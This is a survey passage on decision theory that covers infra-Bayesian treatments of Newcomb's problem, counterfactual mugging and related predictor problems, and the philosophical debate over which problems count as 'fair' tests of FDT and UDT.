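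The problem disappears if Omega errs with a small probability ε. An environment in which Omega predicts two-boxing then shows a full box with probability ε. An agent with the first policy one-boxes when it sees the full box and reaches Nirvana, so the adversary has to choose an environment in which the prediction is correct. The first policy is worth 100(1 − ε) + ε, and always two-boxing is worth 1 + 100ε. Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail are pseudocausal without added error, because the agent has a positive probability of facing the decision that Omega predicts.

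*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes two ways to handle the perfect predictor. One adds occasional random exploration, so the agent has some chance of seeing the box in either state. The other extends the mathematics to allow events whose probability is smaller than any positive real number but not zero. An infinite reward on such an event is then enough to deter the adversary.

The theory also needs a form of continuity suited to unending problems, in which a change in policy at a very late time can have only a small effect on what happens now. A repeated Newcomb's problem meets this condition if Omega fills the box when it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not if Omega requires one-boxing forever. The proof that a best policy exists uses this condition. For an example where it fails, suppose a predictor pays n/(n + 1) at the outset to an agent that will first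 two-box in round n, and nothing to one that never will. No policy is best, because an agent that two-boxes in any given round would have received more by waiting one round longer.

### Updating without losing the plan

An infra-Bayesian agent updates on its observations but keeps track of the possibilities they rule out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent values what may follow as λE[f] + b, where f is the total reward, λ is a weight and b is an amount already settled. When an observation rules out some branches, the agent adds their expected reward to b instead of discarding it.

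Counterfactual mugging shows the effect. Before any rescaling, an agent that has seen tails has λ = 1/2. The excluded heads branch contributes b = ½ · 10,000 = 5,000 in the environment where the agent is predicted to pay, and b = 0 in the environment where it is predicted to refuse. To avoid Nirvana, the adversary chooses the environment whose prediction matches the agent's action. Paying is therefore worth ½ · (−100) + 5,000 = 4,950 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays. UDT calculates the same values before the coin lands.

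Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* extends the approach to agents that face the same Newcomb-like problem repeatedly. It models several versions of Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail as decision processes with hidden states, where the agent knows only that the transitions belong to a set of possibilities. The sequence ends with a theorem that, assuming pseudocausality, relates optimal behaviour in such a process to optimal behaviour in the original problem.

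Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds 1, the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and α is the predictor's accuracy. For an agent that one-boxes with probability p, the expected reward is

11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

One-boxing is therefore best when α is above 0.55, and two-boxing is best when it is below. The agent chose correctly on both sides of the threshold. But it had the full reward table and the value of α from the start, so the experiment tests policy selection and not learning.

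Their agent did learn in a different experiment, where the more rewarding of two options might carry a small risk of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had put that share at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. Rewards depended only on the option taken, so the experiment did not test learning against a predictor. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which leaves open whether the average regret per round approaches zero.

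## Arguments over whether the restriction is legitimate

Every optimality theorem so far restricts how the outcome may depend on the agent. A sceptic may suspect that the restriction serves only to exclude problems on which the theory fails. Philosophers and forum writers have argued about this mostly in terms of "fair" problems, often when discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT).

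### Why some restriction is needed

*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) argues against FDT by imagining a government that tortures everyone who believes in it. A commenter replied that for any theory, one can describe a world where its followers do worse than everyone else, so such an example can't count against any one theory. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise grant that no theory outperforms all others in all settings.

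An unrestricted claim of optimality is therefore false for every theory, and we learn nothing about how to choose by refuting it. Under the torture law, believers in FDT suffer whatever they do. In an extensional problem, every agent faces the same payoff table, so an agent that gets less than the best payoff has taken an action that would give every agent a lower payoff. The restriction to extensional problems thus separates the quality of a choice from penalties for being a certain kind of agent. It does not rule out every counterexample to UDT, which still fails on extensional problems built around a fixed modal theory.

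William MacAskill objected in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that claiming success on fair problems is a weak argument if one cannot define the class or say why it is interesting. This is a good objection to the informal claim, since Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a precise definition. It does not apply to Fallenstein's theorem, which defines the class precisely. In a reply to MacAskill, Abram Demski pointed to single-player games in extensive form as another precise setting, where unfair problems cannot even be expressed.

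### The problems that agents will actually meet

Wei Dai thinks that a class of fair problems is the wrong goal. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, a forum discussion started by Chris_Leong, he suggested calling a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He believed that Gary Drescher had distilled Agent Simulates Predictor from a bargaining game. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human writes 9, trusting the agent to predict this and settle for 1. The agent does so, and gets far less money than the human because it is the better predictor.

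Chris_Leong answered that real problems can be unfair. In some games, an agent that becomes too rational gives the other players a reason to eliminate it. He wanted a class of problems on which one algorithm could get the optimal result every time. Wei Dai asked why we shouldn't instead look for the best trade-off over the problems that we, or our AIs, can expect to face.

Suppose problem P occurs with probability μ(P), and theory T gets utility u(T, P) on it. Wei Dai's standard then asks for the theory that maximizes

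Σ μ(P) · u(T, P), summed over all problems P.

Judging a theory T by its average performance over a distribution μ of decision problems places no condition on how the utility u depends on T. The impossibility results then describe trade-offs between problems. For example, no modal theory wins in both of LaVictoire's proof-searching universes, but if the first occurs with probability p and the second otherwise, the best modal theory wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. However, which theory is best depends on μ, which nobody knows.

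Chris_Leong suspected that doing well on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor means doing badly on others. Wei Dai replied that if one theory handles such problems and another handles the rest, a third can identify the kind of problem and apply the right theory.

This idea still works in LaVictoire's example if the agent may read the text of its problem. Suppose a program takes any problem in Fallenstein's modal language, calculates what each constant agent would get, and returns the action of the best one. The calculation always ends, because the depth of the boxes limits how many levels it must check. PA can verify any finished calculation, so PA proves which action the program takes, and the program gets the same outcome as the constant agent it copies. The program wins in both universes and gets the million from the strict predictor, but it does not get the 1,001,000 that the lenient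 predictor pays to agents whose two-boxing is unprovable.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent must also identify the problem quickly enough for the predictor to follow, which limits how carefully the agent can check. Suppose some problems look the same at first, but the contents of their boxes depend on a long calculation that ignores the agent. In those problems, one-boxing yields 1,000 less than two-boxing. If a fraction r of the cases are genuine, one-boxing without checking further gains 999,000r on average and loses 1,000(1 − r), so it is better than two-boxing if r is above 0.1%. Chris_Leong was right that there is a trade-off, but the expected loss may be small compared with the gain.

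The diagonal construction still applies because a theory that sorts problems is itself a theory and has its own evil problem. Recognizing that problem doesn't help, since whatever action the theory then recommends has the lower payoff. Sorting can therefore cover many recognizable kinds of problem, but not every extensional problem.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Causal decision theorists dispute the standard example, Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper held that the predictor rewards irrationality. David Lewis defended this view in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) against the one-boxers' taunt that two-boxers are poor. He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose. James Joyce endorsed the same answer in 1999.

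Lewis also asked whether one-boxers must at least accept that a predictor could enrich the irrational, and concluded with regret that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million exactly when he predicts the choice that EDT calls irrational. Let p₁ and p₂ be the agent's probabilities of finding the million given one-boxing and two-boxing, respectively. EDT prefers one-boxing if p₁ is greater than p₂ + 0.001, since the extra 1,000 from two-boxing is a thousandth of the million.

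- If p₁ is greater than p₂ + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational. The predictor rewards it, so p₂ is near 1 and p₁ near 0.
- If p₁ is less than p₂ + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational. The predictor rewards it, so p₁ is near 1 and p₂ near 0.
- If they are equal, neither choice is irrational. The predictor never leaves the million, so p₁ and p₂ are both 0.

Each case contradicts its own assumption, so no such predictor is possible. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which two-boxers can still hold that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree. Evil problems don't resolve the standoff, because modal UDT passes its own test on them.

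Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, uses an analogy to explain why one-boxers end up richer. In Bluecomb, an observer puts a million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others take both, one-boxers are richer on average, even though each of them gives up 1,000. Newcomb's predictor might similarly scan brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells concludes that wealth is evidence of rationality only when everyone has had an equal opportunity.

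He then constructs a problem that meets this condition and counts against EDT. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for 6,000 or an invoice for 4,000. The agent can buy the box for 3,000 or take it for free. A predictor who foresees this choice turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and the agent will take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and the agent will buy it. In the other two cases, the predictor sets the light at random. The agent may look at the light first, or pay 2,000 to decide without looking. With a perfect predictor, EDT assigns these values after looking:

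| Light | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

An EDT agent that looks will therefore buy, whatever it sees, and lose 2,000 on average. It foresees this, so it pays the fee, takes the box for free and loses 1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains 1,000 on average. A UDT agent does the same, because the prior probability of the cheque is the same under every policy and buying only wastes 3,000. Wells's argument against EDT therefore doesn't count against UDT.

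### Does the predictor respond to the choice?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers", and that anyone can predictably one-box, whereas nobody can choose to have blue eyes. They add that the causal theorist begs the question. A prize for choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet proves nothing, because we know from other problems that this is a foolish way to choose, but whether one-boxing is foolish is the point in dispute.

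*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* supports the other side with an example in which someone rewards you for honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument. The reward would not make your reasoning any better, as the paper says, but it depends on how you think, so the example lies outside the class of problems that Yudkowsky and Soares defend.

Their reply works for a predictor that runs the agent's code, because the predictor then reads the code only to find out the agent's choice, and agents that make the same choice get the same payoff. It fails if the predictor relies on a sign that doesn't always match the choice, such as Wells's neural property or the existence of a proof in PA, because an agent without the sign can one-box and get nothing.

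Real programs have relied on such signs. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Many entries cooperated if they saw a particular string in the opponent's code and defected otherwise. Filan doubts that this quite makes sense, but thinks simple checks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation. People also respond to how others decide, and may treat two agents that act alike differently if they believe only one is conscious.

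MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their decision algorithm. For example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Because this predictor runs no such algorithm, FDT recommends two-boxing, which MacAskill thinks undermines FDT's original motivation. Demski replies that two-boxing may well be right here, because the case for one-boxing depends on how the predictor works as well as on how often she is right.

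### Is performance the right test?

MacAskill's best-known objection is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent. She left a note saying that she had predicted the agent would take the right box and had therefore put the bomb in the left one. FDT recommends the left box. This violates MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle, under which an agent who is certain of each action's outcome should choose the action with the best outcome.

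The defence relies on the prior. Suppose the simulated agent also sees a bomb, and let D be the loss from burning to death. An agent with a policy of going left loses D with probability 10⁻²⁴, while one with a policy of going right loses 100, so going left is the better policy if D is below 10²⁶. Demski compared MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then calls the bet irrational. Demski holds that every decision problem should come with a "construction", a way of putting agents into the situation, and that we should judge theories by how agents do under the whole construction. Other commenters noted that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem once the traveller is safe.

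One commenter partly sided with MacAskill. An agent that cares only about itself, not its copies, can reason that if it is the simulation, its choice can't harm it, and if it is real, going right saves its life. UDT can't represent this preference, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The disagreement about Bomb is therefore partly about values.

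MacAskill also distinguishes a standard for right acts from a procedure worth following. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly defending a procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. The best procedure depends on the world, and FDT would not be the best in a world where its followers are burned at the stake. He prefers to apply CDT separately to each thing being evaluated, so being someone who cooperates can be best even where defecting is the better act. Demski replied that an asymmetry remains, because in many of the disputed problems agents following CDT or EDT would choose to install FDT for later use, while agents following FDT would choose to keep it. The game between guard and inmate limits this reply, since an agent following the single-output form of FDT would prefer to commit to a different policy there.

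Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which theory does better depends on how performance is measured. People known to refuse blackmailers seldom receive threats, but someone who already faces a threat does better by paying. Schwarz would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", and on that test selfish CDT agents generally do better. A commenter objected that the situations that favour CDT can't arise with a perfect predictor. Schwarz answered that his predictors were fallible. He granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this was an adequate test. He also admitted that he could not prove his own test superior.

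In another of his cases, Procreation, having children would make the agent miserable, but the agent's father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the agent would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them, despite the misery. An agent with such a father who doesn't follow FDT can remain childless. This has the structure of drnickbone's simulation problem, with the father in place of the simulated agent. The case is extensional and shows FDT losing to a rival, but it builds FDT's own verdict into the problem.

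Schwarz also finds "depends" ambiguous in the definition of fairness. Causal theorists can say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem depends on the contents of a box outside the agent's control, so the problem is unfair. Fallenstein's formula avoids the ambiguity because it compares only the outcomes of agents that take the same action, but this doesn't show that the comparison measures rationality.

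### What would bear on the remaining disputes

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate over FDT as an impasse and reports a common suspicion that the two sides are trying to do different things. Some of their differences are still open to argument.

Wells compares wealth only between agents with the same causal opportunities, whereas extensionality requires only the same payoff for the same action. Theorems can establish which theory is best under either condition, but not which condition to adopt. Yudkowsky gives an argument that bears on this choice. A CDT agent accepts a binding commitment to one-box if it is offered before the predictor acts. But if a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless, the same agent declines a commitment not to smoke. So CDT's own recommendations differ between a predictor and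 a mere correlation. A causal theorist can answer that an agent benefits from becoming a one-boxer, although two-boxing remains the rational act.

A representation theorem, which derives a decision rule from constraints on preferences, could help settle the dispute over acts and policies. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem for CDT carries over to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires that an agent who supposes an act also supposes that the act takes place. If FDT refuses blackmail, there is probably no blackmail, so the act of refusing probably doesn't take place. A theorem that derived choice by the prior from plausible constraints would support UDT without appealing to which agents end up rich. A derivation of Guaranteed Payoffs from constraints that UDT's defenders accept would count against UDT.

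Wei Dai and Chris_Leong could both welcome a theorem that some agent is nearly optimal on a natural class of problems with computationally limited predictors. Wei Dai's standard would also require evidence about how often real predictors track an agent's choices rather than something else.
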